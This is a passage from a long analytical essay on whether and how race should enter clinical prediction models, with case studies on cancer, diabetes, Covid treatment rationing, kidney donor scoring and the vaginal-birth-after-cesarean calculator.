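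A similar refinement worked with far more data. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop bowel cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease normally raises a person's risk. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer than White participants, yet fewer reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Zink and colleagues infer that many cancers among Black participants' relatives went unreported.

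The absence of a reported family history therefore means less for a Black patient. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants. A race-unaware model has to use a single weight for both groups. That weight raised the odds by 26%, too little for White participants and too much for Black participants, and the model treated the absence of a family history as equally reassuring for everyone. The race-aware model weighted family history separately for each group and also raised the odds by 38% for Black participants with no reported family history.

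Adding race made the model better calibrated for both groups, but hardly better at ranking people. The chance that it would rank a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 60.8% to 61.1%, where 50% is guessing. Adding race had a larger effect on who would be flagged, raising the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The pattern remained when Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance, though they did not check participants' answers about family history against relatives' medical records. Asking patients about their families more carefully would address the source of the problem and could make part of the race term unnecessary.

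### How a group can lose from its own adjustment

A model can become more accurate overall but less accurate for one group, although developers often assume that every group benefits. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an invented example in which 25 young men and 25 old women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A model that ignores age and sex predicts that nobody has the disease and makes 50 mistakes. A model with one adjustment for age and another for sex makes only 24, but these are all 24 young women, whom the first model classified correctly. The adjustments for being young and for being female each improve predictions on average, but together they make the model wrongly predict disease in young women.

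Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two tests for a model that adjusts for group membership. Each group should do at least as well with it as with a model that ignores membership, and no group should get better predictions by claiming to belong to another. They applied the tests to six medical datasets, with groups defined by age and either sex or HIV status. When the model used the usual method of one adjustment per characteristic, it failed a test on error rates for at least one group in four of the six datasets. The threshold for counting a failure was fairly low, so some failures may be due to chance.

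They also tried including race and sex in a model predicting death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. This reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but increased it for Black men and for men in the "other" racial category. Men in that category would have had more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race. The test sample was only about 400 patients divided into six groups, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

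None of this contradicts Manski's mathematics, because the adjusted models did not produce the true probabilities for each group. But a developer can't cite his argument as proof that a particular race term helps. The developer has to compare the adjusted and unadjusted models on new patients, group by group. If the adjusted model is less accurate for one group, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving that group the unadjusted predictions. That solves the accuracy problem but still uses race, since the choice of model depends on the patient's race.

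### Variation within a group

Even a correct group average can mislead some members of the group. Suppose a racial category combines two communities of equal size, with diabetes risks of 1% and 3%, and a race-unaware model estimates 1% for both. Adding race raises the estimate to 2% for everyone in the category, so everyone is advised to have the test. With *r* at 70, each person in the higher-risk community gains 1.1 and each person in the lower-risk community loses 0.3. The category benefits overall, but half its members get worse advice than before.

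Leaving race out, as critics sometimes suggest, doesn't solve this problem, because a race-unaware estimate averages over an even more mixed set of people. In this example, it also serves the higher-risk community poorly. It would be better to find out what distinguishes the two communities. A patient who knows that she belongs to the lower-risk one has information that the model lacks, and her doctor should use it. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Manski acknowledges that racial categories miss nuances, and he and Mullahy describe the need for race as temporary.

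### Whether patients object

Manski also considered the objection that many patients find the use of race offensive. He knew of no research on how many do, and thought it would be a serious mistake to let an understandable fear stop efforts to make estimates more accurate.

Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that about 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input to a medical calculator, and 88% were if their clinician explained the reason. Only 13% agreed that race or ethnicity should never play a part in clinical decisions. Fewer people, 47%, were comfortable with postal codes, which developers sometimes use in place of race. However, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on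 the calculator, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi also cite Diao and colleagues' nationally representative survey of 1,750 US adults. About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. The phrase "all available information" may have made the first option more attractive. Both surveys measured stated preferences, not whether people trust a doctor less, or stay away, after learning that a calculator used their race.

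Even a small effect on behavior could matter, because the benefit of using race is also small. In the diabetes study, a person with a 5% risk gains about $250 from being screened. If the use of race led six in every 1,000 people to skip such a screening, the loss would cancel the race-aware model's average gain of $1.50 per person. Among Asian Americans, who gain more from the model, it would take about 31 in 1,000. Nobody has measured how many people would skip screening for this reason. Coots and colleagues themselves say that a loss of trust could be reason enough to leave race out.

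Jones and Cerdeña, two critics whom The EDU Ledger interviewed, have a broader worry that doctors who use race lend legitimacy to the idea of race itself, in medicine and beyond. Surveys of patients' comfort can't settle whether they are right. Because the harm would fall on people who never use the calculator, Manski's first premise doesn't cover it.

The objection about trust is easier to answer when the patient makes the decision. Her doctor can explain why the calculator uses race and offer a race-unaware estimate if she would rather not give hers. Most people near the middle of the debate would probably accept this. For the great majority of patients in Coots and colleagues' studies, both estimates would lead to the same advice.

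## Allocating scarce treatment and services

A patient deciding about a statin can ask her doctor for a race-unaware estimate without affecting anyone else, but on a waiting list, a change in one patient's estimate moves another patient up or down. With an accurate model, the manager of the list can work out how many illnesses each way of sharing out the places would prevent, but not how much that number should count compared with who gets the places. The expert panel that Ladin and colleagues convened wrote separate rules for such polar uses and agreed that accurate predictions neither ensure nor rule out fair decisions.

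### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records except for their race. Of these, 800 belong to a group with an 8% risk of dying within five years, and 200 belong to a disadvantaged group with a 12% risk. A treatment would halve any patient's risk, but only 200 patients can receive it.

A race-unaware model gives everyone the same estimate, 8.8%, so the manager cannot rank the patients and holds a lottery. On average, 160 places go to the lower-risk group and 40 to the higher-risk group. Each place prevents 0.04 deaths in the lower-risk group and 0.06 in the higher-risk group, so the program prevents 160 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.06 = 8.8 deaths. With a race-aware model, the manager can give the 200 places to the 200 higher-risk patients, which prevents 200 × 0.06 = 12 deaths.

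| How the manager shares out 200 places | Places for the higher-risk group | Deaths prevented | Death rate afterwards, lower-risk group | Death rate afterwards, higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, without race | 40 (20%) | 8.8 | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Split chosen to equalize death rates | 143 (71%) | 10.9 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Highest risk first, with race | 200 (100%) | 12 | 8.0% | 6.0% |

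Ranking by risk prevents the most deaths but reverses the gap between the groups. A manager who wants to close the gap would stop at 143 places and accept about one more death. Both options require knowing each patient's race.

Moving from the lottery to the race-aware ranking saves 3.2 lives and takes places from 160 people in the lower-risk group. The saving depends on the assumption that treatment halves everyone's risk. If it lowered everyone's risk by 4 percentage points instead, any way of sharing out the places would prevent 8 deaths, and using race would change only who benefited.

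### Places on a diabetes program

Ladin and colleagues describe a ten-variable model of diabetes risk built on the records of about 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes. Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes, and the race-unaware version of the model underestimated their risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle program to the quarter of patients with the highest estimates (roughly those above 10%), Black patients would make up 31% of this group under the race-unaware model and 51% under the race-aware one.

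A moderate difference in risk can shift this many places if many patients have estimates close to the cutoff. A patient just below the cutoff also loses more when places are scarce, as Coots and colleagues estimated for rationed diabetes screening.

The race-unaware ranking puts some lower-risk White patients ahead of higher-risk Black patients, which violates a principle Ladin and colleagues call "equal treatment for equal risk." The percentages don't show how many cases of diabetes either ranking would prevent, because that also depends on who attends the program and how well it works for them. The argument also assumes that the model predicts the right outcome. One widely used care-management algorithm, covered in a later section, predicted patients' costs although its purpose was to find the sickest patients.

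### Two rival principles

Anticlassification and antisubordination lead to opposite choices in the invented example. Anticlassification concerns the inputs to a decision. Under the race-aware ranking, a patient in the lower-risk group can object that someone with the same medical record got a place and she didn't, purely because of race. The lottery avoids this. Ladin and colleagues trace the principle to American antidiscrimination law and to the common conviction that nobody should be judged by skin color. They think it is the main reason people feel uncomfortable about race in medical predictions. A strict form of the principle also excludes variables that stand in for race, which is hard to apply in medicine because illnesses that plainly matter to a decision are more common in some groups.

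Antisubordination concerns the result. After the lottery, the disadvantaged group still has a death rate of 10.8%, compared with 7.2% for everyone else, although the manager could have narrowed the gap. Acting on this principle requires data on race. Ladin and colleagues note that France and the Netherlands ban the collection of such data, which makes disparities harder to study and remedy.

Both principles differ from equal treatment for equal risk. If the higher-risk group in the example were the richer and more powerful one, equal treatment for equal risk would still give it every place, but antisubordination would not.

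In allocation, the panel leaned toward antisubordination, holding that an algorithm should neither worsen existing disparities nor ignore them. When principles of justice conflict, it recommended a fair procedure in which the people affected have a say, the rule is public and open to revision, and patients can appeal. It also assigned developers more of the responsibility when a model's output allocates care directly, with no one weighing other considerations. Participants in a fair procedure still have to choose among the three rows of the table, but the procedure can make their choice more legitimate.

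### Ranking by expected survival

Suppose the manager of the invented program now gives places to the patients most likely to be alive in five years if treated. That chance is 96% in the lower-risk group and 94% in the disadvantaged group. Without race, the manager can't tell the groups apart and holds the same lottery as before, so the disadvantaged group gets about 40 places. Adding race leaves that group with none, because a high risk now moves a patient down the list. The race term is still as accurate as it was when the manager ranked by risk. Using it prevents only 8 deaths, fewer than the lottery does, because the treatment goes to the patients who need it least. Anticlassification and antisubordination therefore both favor leaving race out in this case.

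Ladin and colleagues add that race may have different effects in models of risk and models of life expectancy, and advise developers to consider race separately for each.

Leaving race out of a survival ranking doesn't always protect the disadvantaged group. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an academic organization on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure in very ill patients and does not include race. According to the organization, several studies found that the score's errors in predicting deaths among Black and White patients would divert resources from Black patients. If the score overestimates Black patients' chance of dying, a race term that corrected the error would move them up the ranking.

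### Compensation and reward

*Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities* (Basu, 2023) offers a theory of when race belongs in a model. Basu, a health economist, starts from equality of opportunity, which separates people's circumstances from their efforts. Circumstances are things outside a person's control, such as parents' income or exposure to racism. Efforts are things like diet and exercise, but only to the extent that people choose them freely. Someone who eats badly because no nearby shop sells healthy food has not made less effort in this sense.

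Under the compensation principle, inequality that comes from circumstances is wrong, and society should make up for it. Under the reward principle, inequality is acceptable between people in the same circumstances who made different efforts, and policy may reward those who do better.

Basu also distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate something already true at the time of the decision, such as whether a patient has gallstones, from prognostic models, which predict the future. With a prognostic model, officials compensate or reward people before the outcome occurs, on the strength of the prediction. Basu reaches a different conclusion for each combination:

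| Use of the model | Should it include race? | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Yes | The condition already exists, and race helps to find it where data on patients' circumstances are missing |
| Prognosis, to compensate | Yes | Race stands in for circumstances that make some patients more vulnerable |
| Prognosis, to reward | No | Race also stands in for differences in effort that unequal circumstances produced |

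Basu would include race when predicting how long patients with kidney failure will survive if the goal is to find the most vulnerable. He would be wary of including it when predicting how long they would live after a transplant if the goal is to favor those who would live longest. Removing race does not make the second ranking fair. In a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Should race/ethnicity variables should be used in developing clinical prediction algorithms* (2023), Basu writes that discrimination is likely in any model used for reward, and that including race makes it worse.

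Basu tested the argument by simulating models with and without race and comparing them on an established measure of discrimination. According to the University of Washington's *UW Professor Anirban Basu Addresses ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ With New Study*, errors in the simulated outcomes, inputs and racial labels each caused biases but did not change the basic conclusions. In the simulations, Basu assumes that race is a social category. They can show that his conclusions follow from that premise and from equality of opportunity, but they can't show whether race is mainly a proxy for circumstances in a particular disease.

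The conclusion about reward is the most open to dispute. A transplant program may favor patients with long expected survival in order to get as many years of life as possible from each kidney, not to reward anyone's effort. That is a utilitarian aim, and Basu says that a utilitarian would always include race because it improves the prediction. Under his account, two programs could therefore use the same formula, but the one that rewards effort should remove race and the one that maximizes years of life should keep it. Someone who puts anticlassification first would reject race in all three rows.

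Some models are hard to place in the table. Kidney function equations are diagnostic because they estimate the present state of a patient's kidneys, but their results also affect access to transplants.

### Covid treatments

In the winter of 2021–22, treatments for Covid ran short in the United States, partly because only one available antibody treatment still worked against the omicron variant. Several states used race to help decide who would be treated first.

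The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022) describes Utah's points system. Patients got half a point for each decade of age, one or two points for each of certain illnesses, one for being male and two for being a person of color. Unvaccinated patients needed 7.5 points to qualify, and vaccinated patients needed 10. Being a person of color therefore added as many points as 40 years of age.

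Minnesota's system for rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment gave two points to members of racial minorities. Patients with four points were in the top-priority group, so race alone did not qualify a patient for it, though pregnancy did. The system drew on a university study that found worse outcomes among minority patients even after accounting for age and underlying illness, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022).

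America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, threatened to sue both states in January 2022. Minnesota dropped race the day it received the threat, though officials were already planning revisions because of the shortage. Utah announced on January 21 that it was dropping race, citing "legal concerns" without naming a law. It also dropped the point for men.

The group argued that skin color is not a medical condition like heart disease or obesity, which are known to make Covid worse. This is correct as a claim about causes, but a variable can predict risk without causing it. JP Leider, who helped design Minnesota's criteria, told WPR that the evidence of worse outcomes among minorities was extremely conclusive and that considering race was sometimes acceptable.

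Utah removed the points just as its evidence grew stronger. Earlier in January, the state had put the extra risk of hospitalization for patients of color at 35% to 50%. In the updated figures that The Salt Lake Tribune reported, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders had an extra risk of at least 130%, Indigenous people at least 80%, Asian Americans at least 50% and Latino patients at least 40%. If those figures account for age and illness, the new score underestimates these patients' risk. If they don't, the points for age and illness already cover part of the difference. Either way, the old score gave all these groups the same two points even though their risks varied widely. The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022), which contains the revised score, still reports a significantly higher risk of hospitalization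 in some racial and ethnic groups, based on data from more than 188,000 infected Utahns.

Both states looked for substitutes. Minnesota's new score still counted chronic illnesses that are more common in some minority groups, and the state used a lottery among the highest-need patients. It also sent more antiviral pills to communities made vulnerable by poverty and other factors. Utah promised to stock treatments where communities of color could easily reach them, but did not say where.

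Plaintiffs challenged New York's policies in court, arguing that helping communities of color get treatment in this way violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Georgetown Law's *Roberts et al v. Bassett et al*. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023, which left open whether such rules are constitutional. A health system that adopts a race-aware ranking to reduce disparities, as the GUIDE panel's rules permit, therefore takes a legal risk even if the ranking works.

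### The kidney donor index

On October 31, 2024, the US transplant network removed race from the index it uses to rate kidneys from deceased donors. The index had used the donor's race, not the race of the patients waiting for a kidney.

The index starts with an estimate of how likely a kidney is to fail after transplant, based on facts such as the donor's age, weight and history of diabetes. The network converts this estimate into a percentile by comparing the donor with the previous year's donors. A lower percentile means the kidney should last longer. The percentile determines which of four sets of priority rules applies to the kidney. It also influences whether the kidney is used, since surgeons reject about two-thirds of kidneys above the 85th percentile.

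The old index raised a kidney's estimated risk of failure by 20% if the donor was Black. But *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation* explains that, among kidneys from donors with African ancestry, only those with two risk variants of the APOL1 gene do worse. The index used race as a proxy for these variants, so it rated every Black donor's kidneys as higher risk, even though most don't have two risk variants.

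The network gave accuracy as its reason for the change. At the same time, it removed hepatitis C because new drugs have made outcomes from infected donors similar to those from other donors. It also recalculated the remaining weights using transplants from 2018–2021 instead of 1995–2005. Comparisons of results before and after therefore measure the combined effect of all three changes.

Booker (2025), in *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*, compared the six months before and after the change. The median percentile fell from 69 to 58 for Black donors and rose from 57 to 64 for White donors. The share of Black donors' kidneys that went unused fell from 31.5% to 29.0%, equivalent to about 50 extra transplants. With roughly 2,000 such kidneys in each period, this drop could be due to chance.

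A full year of data gives firmer evidence. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, found that the share of Black donors' kidneys used rose by 4.6 percentage points, against 2.0 points for other donors. Within each band of the index, however, use of Black donors' kidneys fell:

| Percentile band | Black donors' kidneys used, before → after | Other donors' kidneys used, before → after |
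|---|---|---|
| 0–20 (longest expected function) | 98.7% → 95.6% | 96.8% → 97.0% |
| 21–34 | 93.3% → 91.8% | 92.7% → 95.3% |
| 35–85 | 78.9% → 72.6% | 73.1% → 76.6% |
| 86–100 | 37.0% → 34.4% | 27.4% → 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% → 71.5% | 70.1% → 72.1% |

The total could rise while every band fell because many kidneys moved into better bands, where surgeons use a larger share. He and colleagues suggest that transplant centers may still be marking down Black donors' kidneys out of habit. But part of the fall would have happened without any such habit. Under the old index, a Black donor's kidney had to be better on other measures to reach the same band as a White donor's, and surgeons used more of them in every band. That advantage ended when the race penalty was removed. The remaining gap is better evidence of lingering caution. In the 35–85 band, surgeons now use 72.6% of Black donors' kidneys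 and 76.6% of others. Other changes to transplant rules during the year may also have affected the totals.

Little has changed so far for patients on the waiting list. In Booker's comparison, Black candidates received 48.8 transplants per 100 years of active waiting before the change and 47.7 after it, while White candidates received 42.8 and 42.5. No racial group's rate changed significantly. About half of Black donors' kidneys went to Black recipients in both periods. Six months of data cannot show whether the new index predicts kidney failure better, because that depends on how long the transplanted kidneys last.

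## Asking about causes instead of predicting outcomes

The old kidney donor index applied a 20% penalty to kidneys from Black donors. This penalty described an average across a group and did not mean that a donor's race makes a kidney fail. People easily mistake race terms for causes because predictions and causal claims can use the same words.

### Three questions about the same disease

Let *Y* be a heart attack in the next ten years, *X* a patient's age, blood pressure and similar facts, and *R* her recorded race. A doctor might ask how often patients with the same *X* and *R* have heart attacks under usual care. This probability is P(*Y* | *X*, *R*), and a developer can estimate it from the records of similar patients, as long as care stays the same.

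The doctor might instead ask what a patient's risk would be with a statin and without one. This risk is P(*Y*ᵃ | *X*, *R*), where *Y*ᵃ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment *a*. Comparing patients who took statins with patients who didn't won't answer this, because doctors prescribe statins to people they think are at high risk. The developer needs a randomized trial, or data on every factor that influenced both the prescription and the outcome.

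A public health official might ask why Black patients have more heart attacks than White patients. To answer, a researcher has to name a possible cause, such as income, and estimate the gap that would remain if everyone had the same income *m*: P(*Y*ᵐ | *R* = Black) − P(*Y*ᵐ | *R* = White). This requires data on income and on anything that affects both income and heart attacks. The result covers only income, so the researcher has to run a new analysis for each other suspected cause.

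Most models that doctors use to choose treatments predict outcomes under usual care, according to *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024). One is QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the follow-up period. A patient's low score may therefore mean that similar patients are at low risk without a statin, or that many of them started taking one.

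This can make predicted risk differ by race even when the underlying risks are the same. Suppose two racial groups would each have a 12% risk of heart attack without statins and an 8% risk with them. In the first group, 75% of patients started a statin, so 9% had heart attacks. In the second, only 25% did, so 11% had heart attacks. An accurate model that uses race will predict a 9% risk for the first group and 11% for the second. If doctors offer statins only to patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%, they will turn away the first group, which would benefit just as much as the second.

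### Why the weight on race is not the effect of race

An input's weight in a model, called its coefficient, can differ from the input's effect on the outcome for several reasons. The simplest is confounding, in which something outside the model affects both the input and the outcome. For example, a New Zealand model of heart disease, built on data from more than 400,000 patients, predicts an 11% risk for one example woman if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she does not. She should keep taking the drugs because, as van Geloven and colleagues explain, past high blood pressure probably led to both the prescription and the extra risk.

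Researchers have made a similar mistake with race. A 1974 study of asbestos workers found a 13% difference in lung function between Black and White men, and manufacturers later built a version of this figure into lung-testing machines. Horsfall and colleagues write that the study had not accounted for the workers' social and environmental circumstances, yet people assumed the difference was innate.

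Selection can also create an association. Suppose that people who exercise little are more likely to use a COVID-19 tracking app, and so are people with symptoms. The app's users who exercise will then include an unusually high share of infected people, so exercise will appear to increase the risk of infection. Hospital admission can create the same problem with race. If staff admit Black patients only when they are sicker than the White patients they admit, a model built on admitted patients can link being Black with death even if the two groups are equally healthy outside the hospital.

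The "Table 2 fallacy" is the habit of reading every coefficient in a model as the effect of its variable. It is named for the table, often a paper's second, that lists the coefficients. Westreich and Greenland popularized the term in 2013, according to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, smokers had a lower estimated risk of dying from COVID-19 than nonsmokers with the same other characteristics. Those characteristics included lung disease, which smoking causes, so the coefficient for smoking left out the harm it does through lung disease. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but French officials still nearly left smokers out of the groups they advised to shield from infection.

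This fallacy is especially likely with race, because a person's race can affect almost every other variable in a medical model, including income, weight, blood pressure and access to care. In the study of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, neither the 15-point racial gap in heart disease nor the remaining 3 points attributed to the race term is "the effect of race." According to *Reflection on modern methods*, estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

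### What it can mean to call race a cause

A causal question usually compares what would happen under two options that someone could choose. Nobody can assign a patient a different race, so "the effect of race" has to be restated as the effect of something that could differ.

A claim that race causes a health outcome might refer to the effect of how other people perceive a patient. Researchers can test that by changing only the racial descriptor in a case, as Wang and colleagues did with language models. The claim might also refer to the accumulated effect of racism on housing, schooling, stress and medical care. Ladin and colleagues accept only this meaning, and hold that race can cause health outcomes only indirectly, through racism. Or the speaker may mean ancestry, in which case the cause is a gene such as APOL1 and race is a rough proxy for it. These causes call for largely different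 remedies. For example, a gene test would not reduce a clinician's prejudice, nor would better housing change a donor's APOL1 variants.

### Does a predictor need a mechanism?

Vyas and colleagues propose that doctors ask three questions about any race adjustment: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequities. They ask about mechanism because a correlation alone doesn't show what race represents. If genes explained a difference, they write, adjusting for race might be justified, but they consider that exceedingly unlikely. If racism explains it, the adjustment leaves the cause untouched and may discourage clinicians from offering care or lead them to see an injustice as a fixed biological difference.

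Manski replies that risk assessment concerns statistical association, so causal analysis is unnecessary. Ladin and colleagues are slightly stricter, requiring the association to be stable across other patients selected in a similar way.

For a patient deciding about her own care, Manski and Ladin's panel make the stronger argument, even if racism caused her extra risk, because hiding that risk from her doctor does not reduce the racism. Vyas and colleagues' objection is strongest where a race adjustment leads to less care, but their question about inequities already addresses that case without requiring a causal mechanism.

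Still, asking for a mechanism can catch errors early. The STONE score estimates the chance of a kidney stone in emergency department patients with pain in the side. It gave 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, as many as for blood in the urine, and its developers didn't suggest why Black patients would have fewer stones. When other researchers tested the score on new patients, race did not predict stones. The stability condition would also have ruled out this race term, but only after that test.

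Even a developer who cares only about prediction needs some causal knowledge to judge whether an association will last. An association may fail when care changes. In the best-known example, a model of deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk because they had done well under intensive hospital treatment. Sending them home because of their scores would have removed the treatment that had kept them alive. An association may also fail when a model is moved to a new setting. If race stands in for insurance status, its weight may be wrong in a country where everyone is insured.

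Another danger is that the outcome may be recorded more accurately for some groups than for others, but checking for this doesn't take a full causal theory. Ladin and colleagues suggest considering whether the error would make a group's recorded risk too high or too low. Doctors tend to underdiagnose disadvantaged patients, which would make their recorded risk of diabetes too low. The records show a higher risk for Black patients than for White patients, so missed diagnoses are unlikely to explain the difference.

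*From algorithms to action* (2022) calls the slogan that prediction is not causal "unhelpful and confusing" when the aim is to choose a treatment, because the doctor wants to predict what each option would lead to. Such predictions are harder to make because trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, while routine medical records may lack some of the reasons for treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a compromise that combines treatment effects from outside sources with a model of risk. This assumes that the effects also apply to the target population. If few Black patients took part in the original trials, a race-aware estimate of baseline risk does not make the estimated benefit for Black patients any more certain.

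### The calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean

A woman who has had one cesarean can usually schedule another or try for a vaginal birth. Between 60% and 90% of those who try succeed. A vaginal birth means a faster recovery and fewer complications in later pregnancies, but a failed attempt ends in an unplanned cesarean, which is riskier than a planned one. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a US research group, published a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of success from her age, body mass index, birth history and race or ethnicity.

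The calculator was a logistic regression, like UTICalc, and it subtracted 0.671 from the sum for a Black woman and 0.680 for a Hispanic woman, which roughly halved the odds of success. If a White woman's chance was 75%, a Black woman with the same clinical facts got about 60%. Vyas and colleagues point out that marital status and insurance also correlated with success in the underlying study, but the developers left them out of the calculator. Few doctors would have told a woman that she was a poor candidate for labor because she was unmarried. The race terms may have absorbed some of the influence of these omitted variables.

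The calculator's developers had described what happened to women who attempted vaginal birth under the practice of the time, and some clinicians turned that description into a rule for who should attempt it. For *Automating Racism* (2024), Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients in 2019 and 2020. One site's policy was to offer an attempt only to women who scored above 63%. Under the calculator's formula, a Black woman needed clinical characteristics that would have given a White woman a score of about 77% to reach that cutoff. One patient with a White father and a Hispanic mother scored 56% or 40%, depending on which race or ethnicity her doctor selected. Another patient, a Black woman with a score of 12%, gave birth vaginally after her obstetrician defended the plan to a doubtful colleague. In a national survey cited in the paper, 40% of nurse-midwives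 said the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and 21% reported cutoffs that barred or discouraged attempts.

Even a perfect estimate of success would not settle the choice, which depends on what would happen to the woman under each option. If *p* is her chance of success, her risk of a serious complication if she tries is

*p* × (risk after a vaginal birth) + (1 − *p*) × (risk after an unplanned cesarean).

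A woman deciding whether to try for a vaginal birth should compare the risk of trying with the risk of a planned cesarean. With invented complication risks of 0.5% after a vaginal birth, 2% after an unplanned cesarean and 1% after a planned one, trying is safer if *p*, her chance of a vaginal birth if she tries, is above 67%. If the planned operation carries a 1.4% risk, trying is safer when *p* is above 40%. The cutoff therefore depends on complication rates that the calculator does not estimate. It also depends on how much she wants a vaginal birth.

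Those rates may differ by race. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that among Black and Latinx patients, severe complications were more common with planned cesareans than with successful vaginal births, while among White patients the rates were similar. That would support a lower cutoff for Black women. But Black women also had the highest estimated rate of severe complications after unplanned cesareans, which supports a higher one. The study compared completed births, not decisions to attempt a vaginal birth, so it can't show which consideration matters more.

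### What happened after the revision

In 2021 the network published a version of the calculator without race or ethnicity that added treated high blood pressure. In *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean*, Syed, McFadden and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 457 patients. The old version ranked a woman who gave birth vaginally above one who didn't 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the new version. The new version's predictions also matched the observed success rates better. However, only about 37 of the patients were Black.

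In *Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth*, Nittur, Reyes and colleagues (2024) looked at 83 Black and Hispanic patients at one hospital. The old calculator predicted an average success rate of 60%, and the new one predicted 69%. The actual rate was 76%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 85%, a range that includes the new prediction but not the old one.

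Results from another hospital are harder to interpret. Adjei, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, studied 910 attempts, of which 73% succeeded overall and 61% among Black women. Most of the Black and Hispanic women who succeeded had scores between 35% and 65% on the old calculator and above 65% on the new one. The paper concludes that the old calculator underestimated their chances, but this comparison includes only women who succeeded. If 100 women are each correctly given a 60% chance, about 60 will succeed, and all of them will have scores of 60%. Because only 61% of the Black women at this hospital succeeded, scores above 65% could even be too high for many of them.

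National figures cast the most doubt on the Hispanic adjustment. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports that, among people who tried, 77.2% of White, 75.0% of Hispanic, 71.0% of Asian and 67.0% of Black people succeeded. The old calculator had lowered the predicted chance of success for Hispanic and Black women by almost the same amount. These rates aren't adjusted for age, weight or birth history, so they don't show what either adjustment should have been. Black women do have a lower success rate, and nobody has yet shown with a large sample that the new version is well calibrated for them.

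Hikade and colleagues also found that the revision did not change the rate of attempts or the rate of vaginal births in any of the four groups. This does not fit well with the view that the race terms were keeping many women from trying. Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the calculator led to fewer attempts among minority patients. Their interviews show how it could do so but do not establish how often it did, and most of their data came from two sites without cutoffs. Some clinicians had already stopped using the calculator or were entering every patient as White, and others noticed that the score made little difference to women who had made up their minds.

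Attempts did rise at one health system. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* (Foley, Blee and colleagues, 2025) compared births there before the pandemic with births after the revision. The share of Black patients who attempted labor after a cesarean rose from 47% to 59%. The share among White patients rose by the same 12 points, from 28% to 40%, so the increase probably had a cause other than the race terms.

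### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Using a cutoff can make a calculator look better while harming patients. Suppose a hospital treats 100 White women and 100 Black women with identical clinical facts. If they all try for a vaginal birth, 75 of the White women and 60 of the Black women succeed, as the old calculator predicts. If the hospital applies the 63% cutoff, all the Black women have cesareans, and vaginal births fall from 135 to 75. Yet the chance that the calculator ranks a woman who gives birth vaginally above one who does not, counting ties as half, rises from 59% to 90%, because the staff give cesareans to all the women with the lower score.

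van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, define this situation formally. A model with a given threshold is self-fulfilling if it ranks patients at least as well after clinicians start acting on it as before. It is harmful if acting on it worsens the outcomes of some group. They prove that a model can be both, even in a simple case with one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no fact about the patient.

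Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the example of a cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. The center therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients whom it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's accuracy improves. The researchers note that a group that has long received poor care is at particular risk, because an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for its members, and clinicians may then withhold treatment as futile.

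A model's accuracy can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors give an effective preventive drug to everyone with a high score, fewer of those patients fall ill, and their scores begin to look too high. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model well calibrated both before and after clinicians adopt it has changed no outcomes. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and retire a useful one. The hospital needs to check what happened to the patients, as Hikade and colleagues did by counting births.

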